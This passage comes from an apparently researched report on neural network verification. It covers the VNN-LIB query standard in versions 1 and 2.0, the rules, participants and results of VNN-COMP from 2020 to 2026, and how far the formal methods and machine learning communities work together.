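Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues described the format at the 2023 FoMLAS workshop in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*. They allowed 21 ONNX operations, chosen to cover most of the competition's networks while leaving out any whose meaning was not clear enough. They also limited the standard to sequential networks, in which each layer feeds only the next one, and planned to add residual networks, whose connections can skip layers. But the competition had used residual image classifiers in 2022,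 so some of its networks already fell outside the standard it was supposedly based on.

Readers could also misread the paper. Its main example is a network that suggests an acceleration for a car, and it expresses the property as the safe range of outputs, from −3 to 1, whereas competition files describe unsafe outputs. Written the paper's way, the worked example would end with `(assert (> Y_0 Y_1))`. A competition tool would find that the centre of the square satisfies this and answer "satisfiable", so the organisers would count a true property as violated.

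Images raised another problem because each pixel has both a row and a column. One of the two notations that Demarchi and colleagues allowed gives each pixel a single number. In their text, pixels are numbered along the rows, so the second pixel in the top row of an image with two rows and three columns is X_1. The formula below the text numbers them down the columns, which makes the same pixel X_2. The mismatch is presumably a mistake, and they recommended the other notation, but a developer who followed the formula would have verified the network on an image with its pixels in the wrong order.

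The paper also presents CoCoNet, a graphical program for preparing queries. A user builds a network out of blocks, or imports one from ONNX or the machine learning framework PyTorch, then enters limits on the inputs and outputs in a form. CoCoNet saves a network file and a property file. It can also check whether an existing network complies with the standard. Demarchi and colleagues wanted verification experts to have only one format to support, and people in other fields to be able to produce queries without learning that format in detail.

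CoCoNet was the part of the VNN-LIB project most clearly intended for people outside formal methods. The VNN-COMP 2025 website recommended it to entrants, but there is little sign that machine learning researchers adopted it. They could already export ONNX files from PyTorch, and most were not looking for a way to write logical constraints.

### What version 1 left open

By 2025, several of VNN-LIB's heaviest users were openly dissatisfied with it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1 had no formal grammar, so developers had written parsers that accepted incompatible variants. People later disagreed about what version 1 allowed. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1, whereas Ladner and colleagues write that version 1 could not express linear arithmetic constraints.

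Some benchmarks were designed as if a VNN-LIB query could not compare an output with an input. Suppose we want to check in the worked example that y1 never falls below x0. The obvious query is `(assert (< Y_1 X_0))`, which makes such a comparison. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Bak needed one for a benchmark on steering aircraft along a taxiway. Because of what they called "the VNN-LIB limitation", they added a connection that copied the inputs into the output layer, so that the query had to mention only outputs. A benchmark on power grids also had its constraints built into the network, because they contained sines and cosines, which the format did not support.

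Version 1 also assumed one network, run once, but some properties compare two runs. For example, a network is monotonic if raising an input never lowers the output, so a counterexample consists of two inputs. Researchers worked around the single-network limit by merging two copies of the network into one large ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier then can't reuse information about one copy when analysing the other, and that the file it verifies is no longer the file that runs in the product. The need to support such properties was already obvious in 2023, when the FoMLAS volume edited by Amir and colleagues included both the VNN-LIB paper and one on verifying monotonicity, fairness and other properties that compare inputs.

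A version 1 query also could not specify what kind of numbers the verifier should assume. If a property depended on a sum that rounding changes, as in the 2⁵³ example in the opening section, two verifiers could give opposite answers, each correct under its own interpretation. Version 1 had no mathematical definition of what a query means, so nobody could show which interpretation was correct or prove that a program for parsing or rewriting queries preserved their meaning.

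### Version 2.0

Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia sent the new standard to a mailing list on 14 December 2025. The message, Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, came with the full document, and the paper by Roy and colleagues on its theory followed in May 2026. After a line giving the version number, the worked example for ε = 0.03 now looks like this:

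```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.47))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.53))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.17))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.23))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

For ε = 0.05, the same four numbers change as before. The declaration describes a network that takes two 32-bit numbers and returns two. The name `f` is only a label, and the user tells the verifier which ONNX file it refers to, so renaming parts of that file doesn't break the query. A type checker can catch mistakes before verification starts. For instance, it would reject `X[2]` because the only inputs are `X[0]` and `X[1]`.

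A query about two runs declares the network twice. To ask whether y0 can fall when x0 rises and x1 stays the same, we keep the declaration of `f` and replace the assertions with:

```
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [2])
  (declare-output V float32 [2]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

Since y0 = 2x0 − x1, the answer is "unsatisfiable". The `equal-to` line declares that both labels refer to the same file, so the verifier can share bounds between them. A related keyword, `isomorphic-to`, is for networks with the same structure but different parameters, such as a network before and after retraining. A query can also have several inputs or constrain a value inside the network.

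Roy and colleagues also mention comparing a network with a compressed copy, but this is awkward because both sides of a comparison must have the same number type, and the standard doesn't convert between types. If the compressed network returns 8-bit integers and the original returns 32-bit floating-point numbers, a query can't compare their outputs directly. Declaring everything as `real` avoids the error but gives up any guarantee about rounding during the computation, which may well matter to an engineer compressing a network.

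### What a query means

Version 2.0 defines a query as the yes-or-no question of whether, for a given set of network files, some input makes every assertion true. To test a candidate input, you run the network on it, substitute the input and output values, and evaluate each line. The input (0.45, 0.25) makes every line of the ε = 0.05 query true, but it makes the first line of the ε = 0.03 query false.

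It is difficult to define what running the network means, because a VNN-LIB query depends on an ONNX file, whereas SMT-LIB problems are self-contained. ONNX has no formal semantics, and its developers keep changing it. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format has to supply, including its number types, its arithmetic and the function that each network computes. They call such a list a network theory and define VNN-LIB only in terms of it. A new version of ONNX then requires a new network theory but no change to the VNN-LIB standard.

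This approach leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved, because nobody has yet published a formal account of what an ONNX network computes. A working group began writing one for a subset of ONNX in 2024 but had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues wrote. A `float32` query will have a precise meaning only once such an account exists.

Many verifiers treat networks as functions on exact real numbers. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude these tools, so the standard lets a query use `real` in place of `float32`, which explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding. Such a verifier would still give wrong answers on the networks that Szász and colleagues built to exploit rounding, but whoever wrote the query would have accepted that risk.

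Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical definitions and proofs). The formalisation forces the syntax, types and semantics to fit together and exposes ambiguities that are easy to miss in prose. It also gives researchers a definition, which version 1 lacked, from which they could prove that a verifier is sound, though it doesn't itself prove this of any verifier. Agda is an unsurprising choice for Daggitt, the lead author of a paper on Agda's standard library.

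Tool developers have more use for the parsers. Daggitt announced libraries for C++, Python and Julia, and reported that they were two to a thousand times faster than the parsers in some existing verifiers. He also planned to have a team of students offer to upgrade other people's tools.

A standard set of commands lets a verifier report which features it supports, so a team can adopt version 2.0 without handling multiple networks. This makes adoption easier, but a tool that "supports version 2.0" may not support all of its features. The package described on PyPI's *VNN-LIB Python* page can translate a query back into the form used in earlier competitions, so a tool could read version 2.0 files with its core almost unchanged.

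### The 2026 competition

Roy and colleagues wrote in May that the teams behind several leading verifiers, which they did not name, had committed to version 2.0. VNN-COMP used version 2.0 that July. All 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both version 1 and version 2.0. Tools fell back on version 1 when they couldn't read something, so a good result in that track is not evidence that a tool supported version 2.0.

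The smaller extended track is more informative, because four of its six benchmarks existed only in version 2.0. Judging by their names, each appears to have tested a new feature: isomorphic networks, monotonicity, several kinds of input, and nonlinear arithmetic. These four benchmarks contained 200 of the competition's 3,618 problems.

At least five tools solved some of the new queries. A tool could score at most 100 on each benchmark, so at most 200 points in the track were available without reading version 2.0. In the published totals, α,β-CROWN scored 600, Vibecheck 574, PyRAT 478 and NNV 271, so all four must have solved some of the new queries. CORA scored 158, and the only benchmarks from this track that its developers list are two of the new ones.

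The parser in Agate, a new verifier by Shriver, read version 2.0 but did not yet support strict inequalities, so it could not have handled the monotonicity query above. SobolBox accepted only version 1. Ladner and colleagues want to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027.

### Who writes it and who reads it

Formal methods researchers wrote both versions. Stefano Demarchi, Dario Guidotti, Luca Pulina and Tacchella wrote the 2023 paper. Ann Roy, Allen Antony, Andrea Gimelli and Daggitt wrote the 2026 one. Barrett co-wrote neither paper. Gimelli, who had worked on CoCoNet's interface as a master's student in Genoa, is the only direct link between the two groups. By a rough sorting, none of the eight authors publishes mainly in machine learning.

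Roy and colleagues thank 16 other people for suggestions and criticism, including Guy Katz, Omri Isac, Taylor Johnson and Shriver. Most of the 16 develop verification tools or help run the competition. None was on the α,β-CROWN team in 2025 or 2026, but one, Christopher Brix, is from RWTH Aachen, which the competition lists among the institutions behind that tool.

α,β-CROWN is the main tool with origins in machine learning that reads VNN-LIB, but its developers had little visible part in writing the standard. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois, who co-wrote RecurJac, advises the team. The tool uses PyTorch to compute bounds quickly on graphics processors and combines them with branch and bound.

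The team does write queries in VNN-LIB, however. It proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track, one of them with researchers at Northeastern University. These contain 1,006 of the track's 3,373 problems (30%) and include image classifiers, an object detector and vision transformers. A team that only wanted to compete could have left the benchmarks to others, though proposing them is also part of competing, since it gives a team some influence over what the competition tests.

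### Outside the competition

Formal methods researchers use VNN-LIB to connect their tools. CAISAR, a platform from the French Atomic Energy Commission, lets a user write a property once and send it to several verifiers. According to the change log on OCaml's *caisar* page, CAISAR's developers added VNN-LIB output in June 2023, "as supported by" the verifiers α,β-CROWN and nnenum. They were apparently writing for these two tools as much as for a standard.

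Vehicle, a specification language that Daggitt helped to develop, has a similar purpose. It translates one high-level property into both queries for verifiers and a penalty for training. The penalty goes to TensorFlow, another machine learning framework, and does not require VNN-LIB.

At the machine learning conferences, *NN4SysBench* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to independent use of the format. This benchmark collection appeared at NeurIPS two years after a paper on it at WFVML. Its eight authors include Zhang and Kaidi Xu, who work in machine learning, and Gagandeep Singh, who publishes in both communities. The slides report tests with α,β-CROWN and with Katz and Barrett's verifier, Marabou, so the paper applied tools from both communities to the same problems. But VNN-COMP had already used an earlier version of the collection for three years, so the paper isn't an example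 of independent use, though it shows that work for the competition can reach NeurIPS.

No certified-robustness paper at ICML, NeurIPS or ICLR stands out as having used VNN-LIB for its own purposes. This is only weak evidence that none did, because researchers may use a file format in their code without mentioning it in the paper. Finding the name in a NeurIPS paper wouldn't prove that certified-robustness researchers use the format, because the developers of NeuralSAT, a verifier built on solver techniques, also publish there.

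VNN-LIB is probably little used, partly because a standard robustness experiment needs only an image, its correct label and a value of ε, which a Python program already has in memory. A VNN-LIB query for one image from CIFAR-10, a common test set, needs 6,144 bounds, two for each of the 3,072 inputs. The full test set of 10,000 images would need more than 61 million. Version 2.0 doesn't reduce this number, because an assertion can refer only to single elements, not to a whole image. Query files are even less useful for certified training, because it recalculates its bounds every time the network changes.

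For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers for certification and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems, of which 2,994 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. He then selected 60 problems of varying difficulty for VNN-COMP, and these had to be in VNN-LIB. A certified-training researcher may have no reason to write VNN-LIB files until other people's verifiers have to read them.

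To widen the audience, the organisers held a four-hour lab for "the broader AI community" at the AAAI conference in Singapore in January 2026, according to VNN-COMP's 2026 website. Daggitt and Edoardo Manino had half an hour to present the two versions of VNN-LIB, and Manino later showed participants how to create the files. AAAI was a sensible choice for reaching people outside formal methods, but most certified-robustness researchers publish elsewhere.

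### Whose standard it is

A sceptic could fairly describe VNN-LIB as a formal methods standard that a few machine learning researchers adopted so they could compete. Solver researchers supplied its syntax and the convention that "unsatisfiable" means success, and they make up nearly all of its authors. The competition then made the format compulsory, but machine learning researchers seem not to use it where it isn't required.

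Accepting ONNX, which makes up half of every query, was a substantial concession by formal methods researchers. They usually design formats with clean definitions, but here they adopted one from machine learning that has no formal semantics and changes without their agreement. Roy and colleagues had to devise the network theory largely to cope with these problems. In return, verifiers can work directly on the files that machine learning developers produce.

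The complaint about motives is also weaker than it looks. Demarchi and colleagues point out that earlier problem libraries in automated reasoning also developed alongside competitions, and solver developers' desire to win has not hurt SMT-LIB's reputation. It matters more that tools from both communities now accept the same files. Tools such as α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV have to answer identical queries about identical networks, which was impossible to arrange in 2019.

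The weakness is that few machine learning researchers are involved, and most of the evidence comes from one team and its collaborators. If VNN-COMP ended, formal methods researchers would probably maintain VNN-LIB, because CAISAR and Vehicle would still need a common language for sending queries to verifiers. Zhang's team could go back to loading images and networks directly from PyTorch.

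## Participation in the VNN-COMP competition

Entering VNN-COMP takes more work than attending a workshop, because a tool has to run on networks and properties that other people chose. But machine learning researchers can take part without travelling to CAV. The α,β-CROWN team, which comes from machine learning, has won every ranked edition since 2021 and was the only machine learning team competing from 2023 to 2025.

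### Rules that affect who enters

Each benchmark is a set of related verification problems, each with its own time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines of about equal cost, and a team can choose one with many processor cores or one with a graphics processor. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up each tool's scores across the benchmarks.

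This scoring favours tools that can attempt every benchmark. FastBATLLNN, from the University of California, Irvine, is a fast verifier for one type of network. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that it could enter only one of that year's ten scored benchmarks. It could therefore get at most 100 points out of 1,000, and it came last.

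Benchmarks come from a wider group than tools do. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos contributed the power-grid benchmark. Only the tool teams vote on which benchmarks to include, and each team has one vote. Under the system introduced in 2024, a benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and into the extended track if it gets at least one vote (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

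Most tool teams come from formal methods, so the vote could keep networks that interest machine learning researchers out of the main ranking. In 2025, three of the α,β-CROWN team's benchmarks went into the extended track: a vision transformer, an object detector and a controller stability problem. All three moved to the regular track a year later, presumably because more teams thought their tools could handle them.

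### Hosts and attendance

The first VNN-COMP was part of VNN20, a workshop on neural network verification at CAV in 2020. It was a friendly event without a ranking. Teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had between 4 and 40 processors, so the running times were not fairly comparable. SAIL, the Imperial College London group that entered the tools VENUS and VeriNet, described the main goal as standardising and sharing benchmarks.

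CAV hosted the 2021 competition. The organisers presented the results at FoMLAS in 2022 and 2023, and at SAIV from 2024 on, including the 2026 meeting at FLoC in Lisbon. No machine learning conference has hosted the competition.

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) list bringing researchers together as one of the competition's goals in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*. They thought participants could meet through discussions of rules and benchmarks and at the presentation of results. But VNN-COMP's 2025 website stressed that attendance at the presentation was not required, and Wooding (2026) repeated this policy in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*.

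The policy probably brings in teams that would otherwise not enter, but it weakens the results session as a meeting place. A machine learning team can win without any of its members hearing a talk at SAIV. Most of the contact takes place online, starting with a video meeting in April and continuing on GitHub until July. Participants have several months to exchange ideas, compared with two days at SAIV, but they mostly discuss rules, file formats and benchmarks.

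Automation has removed some of this contact too. In 2021, the organisers installed each tool themselves and often had to debug it with its developers. Since 2022, teams have submitted their tools through a website that installs and tests them. This is more convenient for everyone, and a team can now get its tool working without talking to anyone.

In 2023, the competition version of Marabou, the solver by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, gave unsound answers on the vision transformer benchmark. An optimisation program that Marabou relied on could report that no counterexample existed when there was one. Marabou's developers credited the α,β-CROWN team, which had proposed the benchmark, with discovering the problem.

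The α,β-CROWN team, a machine learning group, later contributed SoundnessBench, a benchmark for catching such errors. It tests soundness, a standard from formal methods. Every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample that standard attacks were unlikely to find, so a tool that claimed to have proved any of the properties was probably faulty.

### Results in 2025

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew during the evaluation. The organisers used 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The table below shows the regular-track scores that Kaulen and colleagues report, out of a possible 1,600. Its last column classifies the teams by the rule used earlier for committees, which counts control theory as formal methods.

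| Place | Tool | Team | Main methods | Score | Community |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois | Bound propagation, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | Machine learning |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | George Mason University | Clause learning, abstraction | 1,430.2 | Formal methods |
| 3 | PyRAT | French Atomic Energy Commission | Abstract interpretation, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | Formal methods |
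| 4 | CORA | Technical University of Munich | Reachability analysis | 987.2 | Formal methods |
| 5 | NNV | Vanderbilt University | Reachability analysis | 796.4 | Formal methods |
| 6 | nnenum | Stony Brook University | Reachability analysis | 740.3 | Formal methods |
| 7 | SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | Sampling, optimisation | 593.3 | Formal methods |

Fifth and sixth place depended on how the organisers treated rounding. They had found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another, so they also published a ranking that allowed an error of 10⁻⁶. NNV and nnenum swapped places in that ranking, and α,β-CROWN got the full 1,600 points.

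The tolerance could also make a tool lose points for a correct answer. In the worked example at the start, the smallest margin is 0.1 − 3ε, which is 10⁻⁷ when ε = 0.0333333, so the property is true. But a checker with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would accept the worst corner as a counterexample, and a tool that had correctly proved the property would lose 150 points. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers changed the rule in 2026 so that counterexamples that passed only because of the tolerance no longer counted against other tools.

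SobolBox has no sound method of proof on most problems. It samples inputs, searches near the extreme outputs for a violation, and may declare the property true if it finds none. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still accepts them, and a tool loses points only when another team produces a valid counterexample. NNV also includes a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers come mostly from formal methods, but their rules here are closer to the looser standard that many machine learning researchers accept.

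### Where the leading tools' methods come from

α,β-CROWN grew out of CROWN, a method for bounding a network's outputs that Huan Zhang and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2018. The 2021 entry came from Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia and UCLA. By 2025, all eight team members were at the University of Illinois, led by Zhang and the student Xiangru Zhong.

CROWN bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines and calculates with those lines. Suppose we want to prove that ReLU(x) − 0.5x never falls below −0.1 for x between −1 and 1. Bounding the two terms separately gives a lower bound of −0.5, which is too weak. The line αx lies below ReLU(x) on this range for any α between 0 and 1, so the expression is at least (α − 0.5)x, which is at least −|α − 0.5|. This bound is still −0.5 when α is 0 or 1, but it is 0 when α is 0.5, which proves the property.

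The "α" in the tool's name refers to tuning these slopes by gradient ascent, essentially the technique that machine learning researchers use to train networks. The "β" refers to branch and bound. When the tool splits a ReLU into its two cases, it adds each case's assumption to the bound with a weight β, which it also tunes by gradient ascent.

Branch and bound is an old optimisation technique, and formal methods solvers had long used similar case analysis. Kaulen and colleagues cite a 2018 NeurIPS paper by Rudy Bunel and others as the α,β-CROWN team's source for branch and bound, so the team seems to have taken the idea from other machine learning researchers rather than directly from a formal methods tool.

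Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen built NeuralSAT on the framework that general constraint solvers such as Z3 use. One part of the program chooses a case for each ReLU, and another calculates bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If none is possible, the program records the reason as a clause, a rule that prevents it from trying the same combination again. Solver developers call this conflict-driven clause learning.

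Two leading tools, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, now reuse what they have already proved in similar ways. Suppose a tool has proved that no counterexample exists when ReLU A has a positive input and ReLU B a negative one. NeuralSAT can store this fact as the clause "A is negative or B is positive". The same fact can be written as the inequality a ≤ b, where a and b are 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. Optimisation researchers call such an inequality a cut, and since 2024 α,β-CROWN has derived cuts from the cases it has already verified. With ten undecided ReLUs, either the clause or the cut rules out 256 of the 1,024 combinations. The two teams may well have developed their methods separately, but researchers from either community could now recognise their own technique in the other tool.

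PyRAT, by Augustin Lemesle and colleagues at the French Atomic Energy Commission, uses abstract interpretation. It represents sets of values mainly as zonotopes, in which each quantity is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the worked example with ε = 0.03, the inputs are 0.5 + 0.03a and 0.2 + 0.03b, and the margin is 0.1 + 0.03a − 0.06b, which is at least 0.01. Sharing a and b between the outputs avoids the problem with separate intervals. PyRAT also splits inputs or ReLUs when its bounds are too loose, and it can use a graphics processor.

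CORA also uses zonotopes, and its developers use them to train robust networks. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which add linear constraints to a similar representation. All three calculate the set of outputs a network can produce, an approach their developers brought from the analysis of control systems.

Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the best tools seemed to be converging on bound propagation and branch and bound, run on graphics processors. PyRAT was a partial exception in 2025, coming third without a graphics processor. In 2026, the top eight tools all used one. Other teams have also adopted CROWN's bounds. Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent, implements them, and SuperSimple, by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen, calls the α,β-CROWN team's software library.

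### Team numbers and results since 2020

The next table counts tools because the organisers did so in the early years. In 2020, for example, they counted SAIL's two tools as two teams. The last column shows how many tools came from machine learning groups or from groups that belong to both communities. Roughly sorted, the tools from machine learning groups are α,β-CROWN, OVAL (Oxford), MIPVerify (MIT) and SuperSimple, and those from a group in both communities are ERAN and MN-BaB, from Martin Vechev's group in Zurich.

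| Year | Tools | First | Second | Third | Machine learning or both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 8 | No ranking | – | – | 3 |
| 2021 | 12 | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | ERAN and OVAL | 3 |
| 2022 | 11 | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | VeriNet | 2 |
| 2023 | 7 | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | PyRAT | 1 |
| 2024 | 8 | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | Marabou | 1 |
| 2025 | 8, one withdrew | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | 1 |
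| 2026 | 13 | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | 2 |

The 2021 figure is slightly uncertain because Brix and colleagues give 12 teams in their text and 13 submitted tools in a table. Either way, the number of tools fell sharply between 2022 and 2023, stayed low for three years, and recovered in 2026.

Seven of the 11 tools entered in 2022 did not return in 2023, including those that had placed second and third. Brix and colleagues had already noticed that submissions fell from 2021 to 2022, even though registrations rose from 15 tools to 18. They suspected that the work of supporting the standard formats and so many kinds of benchmark was discouraging teams, especially new ones. The average tool attempted 3.0 benchmarks in 2020 and 7.3 in 2022.

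The decline was partly due to people joining other teams. Christopher Brix co-wrote Debona, which competed in 2021 and 2022. In 2023, Debona did not compete and Brix was on the α,β-CROWN team. Brix's earlier work was in formal verification, so this was a move from formal methods to machine learning, but the table shows it only as one tool fewer.

The loss of machine learning teams is harder to explain. Their side of the competition shrank from several groups to one very strong team. Oxford last entered in 2021 and Vechev's group in 2022, and neither seems to have announced a reason. A group that publishes at NeurIPS may see little benefit in spending months adapting its tool to finish behind α,β-CROWN. Vechev was also working on language models by 2025, which may have contributed.

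The organisers show a similar pattern. Mark Müller of Vechev's group helped run the 2022 competition. Six of the 11 members of the 2025 organising committee were developing tools in the competition, but none was on that year's α,β-CROWN team. Kaulen, who works on certified training, was the clearest link to machine learning.

All seven tools ranked in 2025 returned in 2026, and six new ones joined them. The 13 tools came from 11 teams, because Vanderbilt and Stony Brook each entered two. Four teams had not competed the year before, but three of them included people with earlier connections to the competition. Kaulen was already an organiser, David Shriver's earlier tool DNNF had competed in 2021, and Elena Botoeva of Kent had helped to develop both VENUS and NeVer2, a 2024 entry. Only the team from the University of New South Wales, which entered a tool called ACT, had no obvious earlier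 connection.

α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 points out of 2,400. Vibecheck was close behind with 2,278.6, followed by PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. NeuralSAT solved only 42 fewer problems than PyRAT but gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, whereas PyRAT gave none.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It combines bound propagation, α-CROWN-style slope tuning, zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and branch and bound. Vibecheck solved 3,108 of the 3,373 regular-track problems with no recorded errors, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. Bak has also entered nnenum every year since 2020, and it came eleventh in 2026.

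Until recently, a team needed expertise in both formal methods and machine learning to build a neural network verifier, which gave researchers from the two fields a reason to collaborate. Bak and Wehbe got much of the benefit of such collaboration from published methods and an AI system. If others do the same, the number of tools may keep rising, but it will be a poorer measure of how many researchers are involved.

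Kaulen built SuperSimple on a machine learning team's library and kept it deliberately basic, to find out how much a non-expert could achieve. It looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN's bounds, and stops if neither works. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%, and finished ninth, ahead of four tools that took far more effort to write.

### Three workshop papers traced into the competition

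Three papers presented at WFVML are clearly connected to the competition. Their dates show whether each idea went from the workshop to the competition or the other way round.

Serge Durand, Lemesle, Zakaria Chihani, Caterina Urban and François Terrier presented ReCIPH, a rule for choosing which input to split, at WFVML in July 2022. Brix and colleagues record that PyRAT used the rule when it first entered VNN-COMP, in 2023. PyRAT still used it in 2026.

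The worked example shows why such a choice matters. At ε = 0.03, separate intervals needed five cuts when we halved the inputs in alternating directions, but three are enough if we halve only x0, because the looseness comes entirely from the width of x0. Durand and Lemesle were on the PyRAT team, so they didn't need a workshop to bring the idea to their tool. At most, the workshop gave them comments on it.

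Hanjiang Hu, Changliu Liu and Ding Zhao, by contrast, presented the camera-motion paper at WFVML on 28 July 2023, after the related MetaRoom benchmark had already appeared in that year's competition. Teams had proposed benchmarks between April and June, and the organisers announced the results on 18 July. Both the paper and the benchmark followed earlier work by Hu, Zhao and others, published in 2022.

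MetaRoom tests whether a network still recognises an object when a robot's camera moves very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. The motion has only one dimension, but the benchmark gives separate lower and upper limits for each of 5,376 pixel values. A proof for all images within those limits also covers the real camera motion. However, a network that fails on some of these images may still handle the real motion correctly, because most of them could never come from moving the camera. MetaRoom uses this simplification to suit the competition's tools.

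Individual researchers again linked the workshop and the competition. Changliu Liu co-wrote the workshop paper and helped organise VNN-COMP, and Linyi Li co-proposed the benchmark while co-leading the α,β-CROWN team.

NN4SysBench, the collection of networks used inside computer systems, also began as a 2021 competition benchmark on database indexing. The WFVML paper followed a year later. The α,β-CROWN team and researchers at Northeastern have since added networks that estimate the size of database queries and choose the quality of streamed video.

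The systems researchers had to change some of the networks to fit the competition. A learned database index normally consists of several small networks, one of which selects which other network to use. Most verifiers could not handle that selection step, so the team trained one larger network to do the whole job. The competition gave the researchers tools for checking their networks, but the verifiers checked this larger network instead of the several small ones the researchers would normally have used.

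### Competition papers and the AAAI lab

Since 2025, teams have been able to publish a short paper about their tool or benchmark in SAIV's Springer proceedings. VNN-COMP's 2026 rules require these papers to be four to six pages long and peer reviewed, and state that teams may still submit a full paper to SAIV, CAV or another conference. The organisers borrowed the idea from SV-COMP, a competition for software verifiers.

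The four tools with competition papers in 2025 were NeuralSAT, NNV, PyRAT and SobolBox. None of the papers came from a machine learning team, and the α,β-CROWN team did not contribute one. The rule about later submissions removes one common objection to formal proceedings, but the α,β-CROWN team had already published its methods at NeurIPS, so a short description in a Springer volume would have added little. The format seems to have worked best as a reward for formal methods teams already taking part. Members of the tool teams also reviewed the papers, so the process did little to attract newcomers.

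The VNN-COMP organisers sought a wider audience with a lab at AAAI on 21 January 2026. The first half began with Taylor Johnson and Ziwei Wang presenting the reasons for verifying AI in robots. It also covered the basics of verification, the competition's history and file formats. In the second half, participants could run verifiers in online notebooks and learn how to submit a tool.

The lab addressed the work a new team faces before it can compete, which Brix and colleagues had identified as an obstacle. Registration for the 2026 competition opened a month later, so an interested participant could have entered a tool by July. But of the four teams that had not competed in 2025, one consisted of Kaulen, who had taught part of the lab, and two others included people who had worked on earlier entries. If the lab brought in newcomers, they are more likely to be among those proposing benchmarks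 or to appear in a later competition.

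## Joint papers and overlapping participation

By 2024, after seven years of seminars and workshops, some participants still thought the formal methods and machine learning communities had little contact with each other. In their proposal for NeurIPS, the organisers of WFVML attributed this to different audiences and conferences. Caterina Urban was blunter in the abstracts of three talks. In *Formal Methods for Machine Learning*, presented in Slovakia, she wrote that formal methods researchers had worked on verification with "minimal dialogue and collaboration with the ML community", and that their work was often underappreciated there. *Abstract Domains for Machine Learning Verification* repeats the complaint for work on abstract interpretation.

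The third abstract, *Machine Learning Interpretability and Verification*, goes further and places verification research "almost exclusively" in the formal methods community. This is hard to reconcile with VNN-COMP, which a machine learning team has won in every ranked edition. The statement is more accurate if "verification" excludes certified robustness, so part of the disagreement may be about terminology. Urban also knew the machine learning community's workshops firsthand, having co-written ReCIPH, the paper on splitting inputs presented at WFVML in 2022.

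Favourable judgements are rarer and vaguer. In ICML's description of the second WFVML, the organisers wrote that they were building on "the success of last year", but gave no example of it. Cordeiro and colleagues are more specific, crediting VNN-COMP with an important role in "consolidating the new research community" and developing its standards. However, a competition can consolidate a new community of verification specialists without bringing the formal methods and machine learning communities much closer together.

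### Verification as a programming-language problem

Cordeiro and colleagues attribute the remaining divide partly to software, saying that training and verification run in parallel with few reliable connections. A machine learning researcher turns an informal property into a penalty and trains a network to reduce it. A formal methods researcher writes a property in VNN-LIB and gives it to a verifier along with the network in ONNX format. Both assume that a network can be trained for the property the verifier will check, but the software doesn't ensure that the two properties are the same.

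One definition of robustness requires the outputs to move by at most δ when the inputs move by at most ε, while another requires only that the class stay the same. In the worked example with ε = 0.05, neither output moves by more than 0.15, so the network satisfies the first definition for δ = 0.15, but it still misclassifies the corner (0.45, 0.25). A developer who trained for the first property and verified the second would get a puzzling verification failure.

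A second mismatch, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap, is between the numbers a network receives and what they stand for. A program might encode "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Verifiers usually check every number in between as well, because listing the permitted values separately makes the problem much harder. A verifier could then report a counterexample at 0.97, which stands for neither answer. The third mismatch is between the ONNX copy that the verifier checks and the program that runs.

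Cordeiro and colleagues list five things a complete system would need: a precise semantics, ways to close the embedding gap and the gap between copy and program, proofs that another program can check, and support for training. They found no tool with all five, and in their comparison they credit α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, with none. Their ideal is a single language for the training code, the property and the proof. It would have dependent types, which can mention values, so that "a list of exactly 28 numbers" is a type the computer can check.

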